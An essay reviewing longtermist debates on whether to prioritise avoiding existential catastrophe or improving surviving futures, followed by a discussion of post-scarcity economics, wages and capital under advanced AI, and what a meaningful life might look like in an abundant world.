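If AI safety soon has more money than it can use well, donors who care about the far future will have to decide what else to fund. Some of them want to improve the future humanity gets if it avoids catastrophe, for example by working out what legal rights digital minds should have or how countries should divide up space. Someone who follows Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, would fund this work only if it also made a catastrophe less likely. MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that following Maxipok would mean missing good opportunities and sometimes doing harm.

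### What Maxipok assumes

Maxipok treats all futures without a catastrophe as equally good. That is reasonable if there are only two kinds of future, those worth almost nothing and those worth nearly as much as the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. It also requires that nothing we do can bring about a future in between, so we can help only by making the good kind more likely. Bostrom himself has said that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good.

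He also suggested that futures might divide so sharply because any civilisation that is good enough will keep improving until it is close to the best. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, because a single immortal dictator could end up in charge. The dictator might find out what is morally best and not care, or might refuse to hear arguments that could change their mind.

Futures might also divide sharply if there is a limit to how good they can be. Few of us would give up a future in which a hundred billion people are free, happy and at peace for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, which suggests that such a future is already a large part of the way to the limit. But suffering doesn't seem to have such a limit, since ten times as many beings in agony seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously, and making one of them less bad could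 matter more than anything else. If one happy civilisation is nearly as good as things can get, even a minuscule chance that someone spreads suffering across all of the roughly 10²² star systems humanity could reach would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and there would be no reason to follow Maxipok.

The remaining defence of Maxipok is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi don't know whether this is true. If it is, most futures in which humanity survives are nearly worthless, and avoiding an existential catastrophe means getting people to put resources to their best use. Maxipok would still be correct, but it would no longer be a reason to concentrate on extinction and AI takeover.

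### Futures in between

Even if one use of resources is vastly better than the rest, different groups may use their resources differently. Suppose that a group which makes the best use of its resources controls 30% of the stars that humanity settles, and that everyone else produces almost nothing of value. The future is then worth 30% of the best possible, and it would be worth 31% if the group controlled 31%. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving to settle space and the shares are permanent, raising the group's share by that one point does as much good as raising the chance of survival by 2.7 points.

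This argument works best if a few large groups divide the resources. If thousands of groups with unrelated values shared them, the good and the bad would average out, and nearly every future in which humanity survived would be worth about the same. That would make Dichotomy roughly true again. A few groups seem more likely to divide the resources if a handful of companies and states control the AI that settles space, but this is a guess about a distant event.

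MacAskill and Assadi also think that being unsure about Dichotomy is enough to undermine it. If Dichotomy has an even chance of being true, and futures are spread evenly between worthless and ideal if it is false, then many possible futures are middling and worth trying to improve. A defender of Maxipok could reply that the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy is true, so we should act as if it is. But this reasoning is another form of fanaticism, because it implies that we should give still more weight to a theory on which the best futures are a hundred times better again, and so on without end.

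### A world government that removes one risk

To see how an action could reduce existential risk and still do harm, MacAskill and Assadi split its value into two parts:

(Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀).

If we take the action, Pₓ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future given that we avoid it. P₀ and K₀ are the same quantities if we waste the time or money instead. The first part is the benefit from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is the benefit from a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is that doesn't come from preventing a catastrophe.

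In their example, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, so that the future would always be 5% worse. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the two parts are

(1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 and 1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

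The world government lowers the expected value of the future from 99 to 95, yet anyone who follows Maxipok should support it. The world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of catastrophe of more than 5%.

The result depends on the harm being permanent. If humanity lasted a million years but the government fell after one century, the second part would shrink from −5 to −0.0005, and the government would be well worth having.

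A trajectory change can be a permanently smaller population, with no change in values or politics. Alexandrie and Eden's *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* uses standard economic models in which the number of children people have depends on the amount of capital per worker. In these models, a war that destroyed a tenth of the population and a tenth of the capital would leave that ratio unchanged, so the population would stay a tenth smaller than it would have been without the war. If the value of the future is proportional to its population, removing a 10% chance of such a war does as much good as removing a 1% chance of extinction.

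One case where Maxipok gives the wrong answer doesn't refute it as a rule of thumb. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the stronger claim that, in the most important decisions, any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. People can use Maxipok to save time without believing that, perhaps because they think most things that could permanently damage the future would leave less than a tenth of its value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway.

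The main question for them is whether another rule would lead to better decisions. MacAskill and Assadi propose working on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This rule includes more of what matters but is much harder to apply. For example, improving the surviving future from 10% to 10.01% of the best possible would qualify, but nobody could measure that change.

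### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, compares the potential gains from preventing catastrophe with those from improving the future. It defines Surviving (S) as the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, where a catastrophe is anything that makes it nearly certain that the future's value will be within 0.1% of zero. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid catastrophe, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one so good that there is only a one-in-10,000 chance of doing better.

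Since a catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing, the expected value of the future is

S × F + (1 − S) × 0 = S × F.

Humanity also has to survive later centuries. The model assumes the chance of that is fixed and leaves it out, because a fixed chance multiplies the value of every option by the same amount.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which makes the expected value of the future 8% of the best feasible. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every future in which we survive the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk. Flourishing could be this low because a future might be wonderful by our standards and still miss most of what was possible.

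In general, the ratio between the two gains is

S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S).

The first four rows of the table use MacAskill's or Forethought's figures, and the last two are more pessimistic about survival.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
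| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 points | 25 points | 1 |
| 10% | 50% | 45 points | 5 points | 0.11 |

MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, concedes that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe very likely. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, replied that estimates of AI risk below 10% don't hold up once you look at the problem in detail. But MacAskill's argument doesn't require an estimate that low. If Flourishing is 10%, there is more to gain from preventing catastrophe than from improving the future that survives only if the risk is above 90%. On LessWrong, where the piece also appeared, MacAskill put his own estimate a little under the 20% in his example.

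The ratio is a poor guide to how much good a donor can do. Suppose we learn that the best feasible future is ten times better than we thought, while the future we expect stays the same. Flourishing falls from 10% to 1%, and the ratio rises from 36 to 396. But every project that would improve the future does as much good as before. The ratio rises only because there is more room for improvement, most of which may be impossible to achieve.

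Another commenter, JackM, objected that surviving this century isn't enough, because humanity also needs lasting safety. MacAskill answered that later risks reduce the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. If humanity had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving later centuries, the gains of 2 and 72 points would become 0.2 and 7.2, and the ratio would still be 36. He is right about the ratio, but both kinds of work would then look ten times less valuable compared with bednets, which is what concerned Thorstad. The model also leaves out how much people alive today would benefit from not being killed, which is far more than they would gain from better rules for distant galaxies.

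On the other hand, preventing some kinds of extinction may save less of the far future than it seems. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, Forethought thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually, because the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. An AI that took over, however, could spread through space and leave nothing for any later species.

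### Which worlds get saved

A world that needs saving from catastrophe may not be typical. In *Which World Gets Saved*, Trammell (2018) supposes we don't know whether violence will keep declining until humanity is at peace or people will always go back to wars and mass torture. If the future is very good in the first case and very bad in the second, preventing nuclear war mostly saves worlds with a bad future, because nuclear war is more likely in violent worlds. Deflecting asteroids doesn't have this problem, since an asteroid is as likely to hit a peaceful world as a violent one. A reader replied that nuclear war could also start by accident, and Trammell agreed that preventing nuclear war and deflecting asteroids may not differ much in this respect.

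Forethought's version has numbers. Our world is equally likely to be one of two kinds:

| | Well-run world | Badly run world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% |
| Flourishing | 19% | 1% |

On average, the risk is 20% and Flourishing is 10%, as in MacAskill's example. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we hadn't prevented it. This is much more likely in the badly run world, and the probability that we live there rises from 50% to

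0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%.

Expected Flourishing in the world we saved is therefore

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%.

Removing all the risk in both worlds would now add 0.38 points to the expected value of the future, about a fifth of the 2 points we would have estimated. Perfecting the future would add about 70 points, which is about 185 times as much as removing the risk, up from 36 times.

These results depend on the assumption that dangerous worlds are also bad ones. In a reply to MacAskill, the commenter Larks argued that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also driven much of human progress. A world with a single all-powerful government might be safer but worse. If we swap the two Flourishing figures, so that the dangerous world has 19%, expected Flourishing after a narrow escape is 18.1% and the ratio falls to about 20.

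Ben West, another commenter, said his estimate of the risk depends on technical questions, such as how hard alignment is, that have little to do with how good the future would be. MacAskill replied that we have to consider only worlds where our work made the difference. In those worlds, alignment was possible but nobody else had done what was needed, so he expects them to be in a mess. This is a sensible reason to lower expected Flourishing somewhat, though a society can neglect one technical problem without being badly run in general. Forethought offers the 1.9% only as an illustration and calls the direction of the effect debatable.

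### Whether anyone can improve the future

MacAskill considers tractability the weakest part of his case. Engineers can work on alignment without anyone's permission, and a single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Giving AI systems rights or deciding who may settle other star systems would require laws and probably treaties, which some people would oppose out of self-interest. Many of these questions will arise only after AI is far more capable. By then AI may do most of the thinking about them, and today's work may prove irrelevant or have unintended effects. The work may also come too late, since AI safety took many years to become a proper field. Forethought says that work on Flourishing looks better if human-level AI is at least three years away.

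Forethought's main answer is that AI safety once looked just as hopeless. A decade ago there were very few places to work on it or donate to, and MacAskill and Trammell were sceptical. Researchers made progress by studying early versions of the problem in existing systems. People could do the same for Flourishing by deciding what values today's AI should have, or by settling who owns the minerals in asteroids before the ownership of star systems is in dispute. The comparison is encouraging, but AI safety researchers could test their ideas on real models, while nobody will know for a long time whether a rule for asteroid mining affects later rules for star systems.

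Forethought also argues that tractability varies less than people think. Suppose doubling the money spent on an ordinary problem solves 10% of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, which means multiplying spending by about 1,000. Problems much harder than that are usually impossible for a clear reason, and Forethought sees no such reason here.

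MacAskill and Trammell estimate that non-Flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of catastrophe, 10 to 100 times as neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, so the next dollar should do about 100 times as much good if spent on Flourishing. Forethought nevertheless concludes only that work on Flourishing is at least comparable in value to work on survival. This caution is wise, but it means that MacAskill and Trammell don't fully trust their own estimates. For the two kinds of work to be equally good, Flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times less tractable, or the estimates of scale and neglectedness would have to be too high.

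The estimate of neglectedness is also open to question. MacAskill expects people to spend much more on preventing catastrophe once they understand the danger, because they strongly want to survive, while few care whether people thousands of years from now make a subtle moral mistake. Rohin Shah replied that people often fail to protect themselves when it takes foresight. Ageing kills nearly everyone, yet people spend more on their local sports team than on research against it. America's low spending on asteroid defence supports Shah. If people don't act on their wish to survive, preventing catastrophe will stay more neglected than MacAskill expects. If they only lack information, a campaign to inform them could raise a lot of money, which would make work on survival more tractable.

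### A cause people can agree on

Preventing extinction has the advantage that people with very different values can support it. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* on whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which we survive, one participant was uncomfortable with doing more than making sure there is a future, because many visions that seemed fine a century ago would seem bad today. Another thought far more people would join a campaign against extinction than one to spread flourishing through the universe.

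MacAskill shares the worry about utopias, and says we should assume we have almost no idea what the best future looks like. He therefore wants to keep many futures open and make big decisions carefully. That approach may be easier to agree on than any particular utopia, but it is still harder to agree on than the goal of survival.

JackM argued that improving the future is the safer choice, since survival is good only if the future is good. The Surviving and Flourishing model assumes that it will be. If the future were bad on average, raising the chance of survival would do harm. West answered that specific proposals for improving the future are rarely so safe. For example, giving digital minds rights might protect them from abuse, but they could soon outnumber and outvote people. MacAskill accepted both points. West's matters more to donors, because they have to fund specific proposals.

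Even extinction is hard to define. The *Discussion Thread* defined "our" extinction as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds. If an AI killed every human and went on to settle the galaxy, that might not count as extinction, so some participants classed most work against AI takeover as improving the future. Forethought's model counts the same work as Surviving, because it treats a takeover by AI with worthless goals as a catastrophe. A vote for or against preventing extinction therefore doesn't show how much someone values AI safety.

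### What longtermists now prioritise

Longtermists have been paying more attention to dangers that wouldn't kill everyone. At a recent Existential Security Summit, MacAskill asked participants where they would send a very capable person who could work on anything. Their top choice was the danger of a few people using AI to concentrate power, followed by misaligned, power-seeking AI. AI's effects on how society reasons and makes decisions tied for third with how to govern the world after human-level AI arrives. Engineered pandemics and other biological risks came fifth, ahead of AI character, AI welfare and rights, and space governance. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not representative.

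The Effective Altruism Forum also devoted a week in April 2026 to MacAskill's essays, announced in *Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026). This shows interest in the subject but is not evidence that readers changed their minds.

Longtermists who have noticed the shift give several reasons for it. Current AI systems understand what people want better than many of them expected, which makes misalignment seem somewhat less likely to kill everyone. AI is advancing slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to use it to take power, but perhaps too fast for governments to stop them. Some admit they may partly be following fashion. Concern about tyranny also makes it easier to work with people who care little about the far future.

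Funding hasn't shifted to the same extent. MacAskill estimates that longtermists and others concerned about AI safety still put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work into AI safety as into preventing people from seizing power with AI. Donors can't quickly close that gap, because there are still few organisations to fund. Forethought advises many people who want to work on Flourishing to build up skills or savings until there are more opportunities. It adds that private donations could be especially useful, because Coefficient Giving would not want to fund much of this work.

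## What a post-scarcity world would and would not solve

Work on improving the future matters less if safe AI would make most of the improvements anyway. Many people hope it will, reasoning that once machines can make almost anything, nobody will have to be poor and most of the problems people now campaign about will go away on their own.

Post-scarcity is a condition in which ordinary material goods and services cost so little that nobody has to go without them. A country can be very rich on average and still not reach it, because even the poorest person must have enough. It also depends on incomes, since someone with no income and no help can't buy a loaf of bread even if it costs one cent.

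Post-scarcity is different from the end of work. People in a post-scarcity world might keep working because they enjoy it or want luxuries, and machines could take every job while the people who used to do them went hungry. Post-scarcity also doesn't require unlimited resources. A house would still take up land and a hospital would still use energy, but there would be enough land and energy for everyone.

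The claim that safe AI would solve most other problems has four premises:

1. AI makes ordinary goods and services very cheap.
2. Everyone gets enough of them.
3. Having them satisfies people's wants.
4. People whose wants are satisfied live well.

If the first two claims are true, the world has reached post-scarcity. Someone can accept both and still worry about what comes next, as the British economist John Maynard Keynes did almost a century ago.

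### What Keynes predicted

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, written during a world depression, Keynes (1930) predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times as well off within a hundred years. Even an eightfold rise would take growth of only 2.1% a year. He assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population. Both happened, but the prediction has still held up. British income per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, according to the economic historian Crafts, even though Britain had grown more slowly than most advanced economies. Government Executive (2016) reported that the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman thought the United States was on track for the full eightfold rise.

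Keynes is better known for the fifteen-hour week, which he proposed as a way to share out the remaining work, not as an estimate of how much labour the economy would need. He thought people would be miserable with nothing to do, and that three-hour shifts would put off the problem for a long time.

Working hours have fallen much less than Keynes predicted. The average American working week went from 47 hours in 1930 to just under 39 in 1970, then stayed just below 40 for nearly five decades. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and over a quarter less by 2011, but his fifteen-hour week would be 780 hours a year. Keynes was still right that hours would fall. Our World in Data (2024) puts the average worker in rich countries at between 2,700 and 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and between 1,300 and 1,800 recently.

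Average hours per worker also don't reflect changes in who works. Freeman notes that hours of paid work per American adult rose by 10% between 1970 and 2005, as more women took jobs, while hours of housework fell.

Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, blames inequality for most of Keynes's mistake. Average income rose as Keynes expected, but the typical family's income rose much more slowly, so most families never became rich enough to work only fifteen hours a week. This can't be the whole explanation, because well-paid Americans tend to work longer hours than badly paid ones. Freeman's explanation, that people gain more from working long hours when pay is very unequal, fits them better. Friedman adds that people get used to what they have and want what those around them buy.

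Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which we feel regardless of what other people have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them puts us above others. He expected a rich society to satisfy the absolute needs but conceded that the relative ones may be insatiable. He seems to have underestimated how much people would work to satisfy them.

### What stays scarce when machines do the work

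Advanced AI could raise output far beyond what Keynes imagined, because the economy would no longer need human labour to grow. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing food or energy. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, and growth can continue without it. Any bottleneck work that only people could do would limit growth, so in his model the economy eventually automates all of it, and output then grows as fast as computing power.

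Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, assumes that computing power grows without limit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that minerals, space and energy may run short even if labour doesn't. They also thought AGI might be a long way off, since the best AI then scored 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 and the average person 62%. That evidence is out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 95.8%, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

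Energy is limited, but the world is far from the limit. It uses about 20 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would match that amount in about 95 years. Post-scarcity needs much less than that. If all 8.3 billion people used as much energy as the average American does now, the total would be about 75 terawatts, a little under four times present use.

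Land that is close to other people or unusually beautiful would also stay scarce, because robots can't make much more of it. Other land can be cheap. The price of the median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that only about 5% of world income goes to the owners of land and other natural resources, excluding the value of urban locations. They expect this share to stay low until solar panels and robot factories start to fill the planet.

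The most beautiful beach in the world is what the economist Fred Hirsch in 1976 called a positional good, something that people can have only if others don't. Suppose 100 families want the ten houses on a lake, and the ten richest outbid the rest. If every family becomes ten times as rich, the same ten get the houses and pay about ten times as much. As food and furniture became cheaper, people could spend more of their income bidding for positional goods. They would be much better off than now, but many would still feel short of money.

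Human attention is also limited. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week. In a two-person conversation, each person gives as much time as they receive, so the average person can't receive more undivided human attention than they give, however rich the world becomes. AI could replace some human attention. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that never tires and knows its patient perfectly, and doubts that people would insist on a human one. But Thompson and colleagues point to sport, where the human struggle is much of what people pay to see.

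Material abundance would not make political power less scarce, since a larger say for one group means a smaller say for everyone else. Abundance might settle arguments about who pays for hospitals, but it would do less to settle arguments about religion, borders or the treatment of animals, which aren't mainly about a shortage of goods.

So the first premise is fairly safe for ordinary goods, and the third is false for anything people want because others lack it.

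### Who would receive the income

American workers' pay and benefits had already fallen to 53.0% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The share was between 60% and 66% for much of the post-war period (Texas Border Business, *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*). Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* puts workers' share of gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy, at 49.6%, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970.

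AI can't explain most of the decline in workers' share of income, because it began decades ago. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Economists also blame globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of a few very large firms. Some of the fall comes from accounting, since official figures count the earnings of many partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit. About 17 cents of every dollar of income only covers the wear and ageing of equipment. But even after subtracting that and taxes, the share of income going to profits, interest and rent has risen from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%.

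In the past, building more machines did not by itself push labour's share towards zero, because machines needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model, if capital per worker grows k-fold, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is multiplied by

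k^((σ − 1)/σ).

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and labour 60%. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 0.5, doubling the capital per worker lowers capital's share to 25%. If σ is 2, doubling it raises capital's share to 49%, and a hundredfold increase raises the share to 87%. Most studies find that σ has been below 1. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to push it well above 1, because robots can operate without workers, and they conclude that nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of capital.

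Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but disputes that it must approach 100%. It would do so only if machines either replaced people perfectly at every task or kept multiplying forever. Machines will keep multiplying only if the return on one more always exceeds what investors require. If a machine loses 30% of its value each year because better ones keep appearing, and investors want 3% for waiting, the return must stay above 33% however many machines there already are. Rapid AI progress makes this condition harder to meet because old machines lose their value faster.

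This is a good objection to the extreme prediction, but a worker who lives on wages has more reason to care about the size of the wage than about labour's share. The two can move in different directions. In the simplest case of Restrepo's model, where all work is a bottleneck, output after automation is

Y = A × (Q + H).

If Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power needed to do everything human workers do, and A is the output from each unit of computing power, then total wages are A × H, because workers earn what it would cost to replace them with computers. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows, even though wages don't fall.

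Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can do 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On that crude measure, computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8 million-fold to match 8.3 billion brains, which would take 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. AI may need much more or much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, so these figures are only illustrative.

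Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as they did before. If they don't do this in an efficient, competitive economy, they must be producing at least as much where they are, and their pay reflects that.

The argument works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would also need land and energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and land rents combined would rise in any case. That doesn't help a worker who owns no land. Thompson and colleagues add that he compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers might lose by moving from partial to full automation. Some people would lose even if the total rose, because workers' wages drop at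 once when AI suddenly becomes able to do the last task that only members of their trade could do.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, is gloomier about wages. In its model, wages can rise forever if there are always harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if machines can do everything. A fixed supply of inputs such as land may make the fall worse. The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what is scarce. Nobody yet knows which assumptions will be right, so it would be rash to rely on wages to keep people out of poverty.

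The alternative is to live on income from capital, which most people don't have. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares held by households, while the poorer half own 1%. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. According to Trammell and Patel, if all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. The highest any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

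Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones. They have grown by importing equipment and putting cheap labour to better use. Trammell and Patel credit Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with pointing out that this stops working when labour is no longer needed.

### What it would take to end poverty

Ending poverty would take only a small part of the wealth AI could create. Giving everyone alive $10,000 a year would cost $83 trillion, about 70% of the roughly $120 trillion the world now produces each year. If AI made output ten times as large, the same payments would take about 7%.

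Trammell and Patel want a steep global tax on capital, mainly to stop inequality from growing without limit. They admit it would be hard to enforce. If capital earned 100% a year, a high-tax country could have half as much capital as its rival within a year, even if owners moved only their new profits elsewhere. Albrecht objects that the tax would hurt workers even if every country adopted it. People would save less, so there would be fewer machines and lower wages for as long as wages mattered.

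But keeping everyone out of poverty is a more modest aim than limiting inequality. A tax on natural resources doesn't have either problem, because landlords can't move land abroad or stop producing it. Trammell and Patel dismiss it as a way to limit inequality because it can't raise more than the 5% of income that resources earn. In an economy ten times as large as today's, 5% would be $60 trillion, or about $7,200 for every person on Earth. The owners of robots would still be immensely rich, but the tax could pay for a lot of very cheap food, housing and medicine. Korinek and Lee Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, favour taxing consumption when AI first displaces labour, but warn that this may not raise enough later if AI systems come to use much of what the economy produces.

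The second premise is therefore affordable, but somebody has to choose to pay for it. Workers have some power to insist on it because they can stop the economy by striking, and they would lose that power if nobody needed their labour. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI firms could gain overwhelming political influence. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, partly because ordinary people would still be able to cause destruction, for instance with biological weapons. A reader of their essay replied that such weapons mostly threaten humans and would do little damage to a state that runs on machines. The same reader doubted that humans would keep owning the capital at all, because AIs would understand the new kinds of investment better.

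### Living well without being needed

Keynes thought that no country could look forward to an age of leisure without dread. He saw the rich of his time who had no duties or ties as an advance guard for everyone else, and believed most of them had failed disastrously. Later evidence is more encouraging. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, found that Swedes who had won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over five years later. But lottery winners live in a society that needs people's work, and most keep working.

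Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which humanity has avoided catastrophe, governs itself well and has developed technology about as far as it can go. People who didn't need jobs would still have plenty to do, such as keeping fit, learning languages and bringing up children. Bostrom asks what would happen if nobody needed to make an effort for anything. You could still go to the gym, but you wouldn't need to, because a drug could keep you fit. A machine could put French into your brain, and a robot might be more patient with children than their parents are.

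He thinks much of what makes life good would remain. People could feel great pleasure from beauty or understanding as well as from a drug. They could do things for their own sake, the way people dance without trying to get anywhere. It is harder to see what would give them a purpose.

One of Bostrom's answers is that people can adopt goals that only their own effort can achieve. A helicopter can't help someone whose goal is to climb a mountain on foot. This resembles the philosopher Bernard Suits's account of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where playing a game means choosing to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Suits thought that people in utopia would spend their time on games, but he expected many of them to find life not worth living unless they believed they were doing something useful.

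Pursuing a goal you invented yourself can also feel like pretending, particularly if you can drop it when it becomes difficult. Bostrom suggests that people could alter their minds so that they cared about such goals, or could get goals from one another. For example, if a friend wants a poem you wrote without help, no machine can supply it. People might also have purposes they didn't invent, such as keeping a promise to someone who has died, or continuing a tradition that would end if machines took it over.

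Restrepo fears that people would still lose the sense that others depend on them. Work gives them that sense now, since the economy would collapse if half of us stopped. After AGI, he writes, "we would not be missed". Bostrom's example of the poem partly answers this fear, because friends and families miss a particular person and don't want a more efficient replacement. It is less comforting for people who have few such ties and now feel useful mainly at work. Thompson and colleagues add that once people's basic needs are met, they may look to work for creativity and learning, and automation would frustrate them unless AI could offer something else as fulfilling.

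The long lives that AI might bring could also be dull. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that someone whose character stayed the same would eventually run out of things worth doing. Bostrom distinguishes feeling bored from having a monotonous life. Technology could abolish the feeling, but someone who could no longer feel bored might happily do the same trivial thing for a thousand years.

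That possibility undermines the fourth premise. If people can change what they want as easily as what they have, they can satisfy every want by wanting very little. Someone who rewired their brain to enjoy only counting blades of grass would have no unmet wants, but most of us would still think they had wasted their life. Others would say there is nothing to regret if the person is happy. More wealth would not settle that disagreement, and a contented society might never notice that it had got the answer wrong.

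## Why an abundant future could still fall far short

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a common-sense utopia, a rich society without that kind of empty contentment. Its people are free and active as well as happy. About a hundred billion of them are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and can choose among many cultures. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little.

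Moorhouse and MacAskill think a materially abundant world where nearly everyone has what they want may still contain only a small part of the value humanity could achieve. Flourishing could therefore be low despite the abundance.

### Measuring a future by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill give extinction a value of 0% and the best feasible future a value of 100%. A future is worth 30%, for example, if getting it for certain is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

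In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (2025) apply this test to the common-sense utopia (finm is Moorhouse's username). They compare getting that utopia for certain with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Anyone who prefers the certain utopia is judging it to be worth more than 10% as much as the best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse share that intuition but conclude it is mistaken. They don't say anyone should take the gamble, since it could be wrong to impose such a risk on other people even if the expected outcome were better.

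Critics can use this definition of value to argue that the utopia is worth a lot. If most people would still reject the gamble after careful thought, that is evidence for the critics' view, and only a strong argument could override it.

### Failings that nobody might notice

People in past societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery or the subjection of women. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, according to most moral outlooks, we are living through a moral catastrophe too. Someone who cares about animals sees tens of billions of them leading miserable lives on farms. A religious conservative sees most people following the wrong faith or none, and an opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year. These people can't all be right, but if any of them is, most of the world is overlooking something terrible.

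A common-sense utopia could have failings of the same kind. Its digital minds suffer very little, but they might still be much worse off than they could be, especially if people owned them like software. Owning them might be wrong even if they enjoyed their work. If switching one off counts as killing it, the society might kill on an enormous scale without noticing. Giving digital minds full rights would avoid these problems, but they could then outvote humans, which would be a disaster on the view that distinctively human values matter.

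The society might also have the wrong theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think that only good and bad experiences matter. Others think that wellbeing consists in getting what you want, or that knowledge, friendship and beauty are good for people in themselves. Health and money are useful on all of these theories, so the best ways to help people today are mostly the same whichever is true. That would change once engineers could design minds to order. A galaxy of blissful minds that knew nothing and loved nobody would be wonderful if hedonism is true, but nearly worthless if wellbeing depends on friendship and knowledge.

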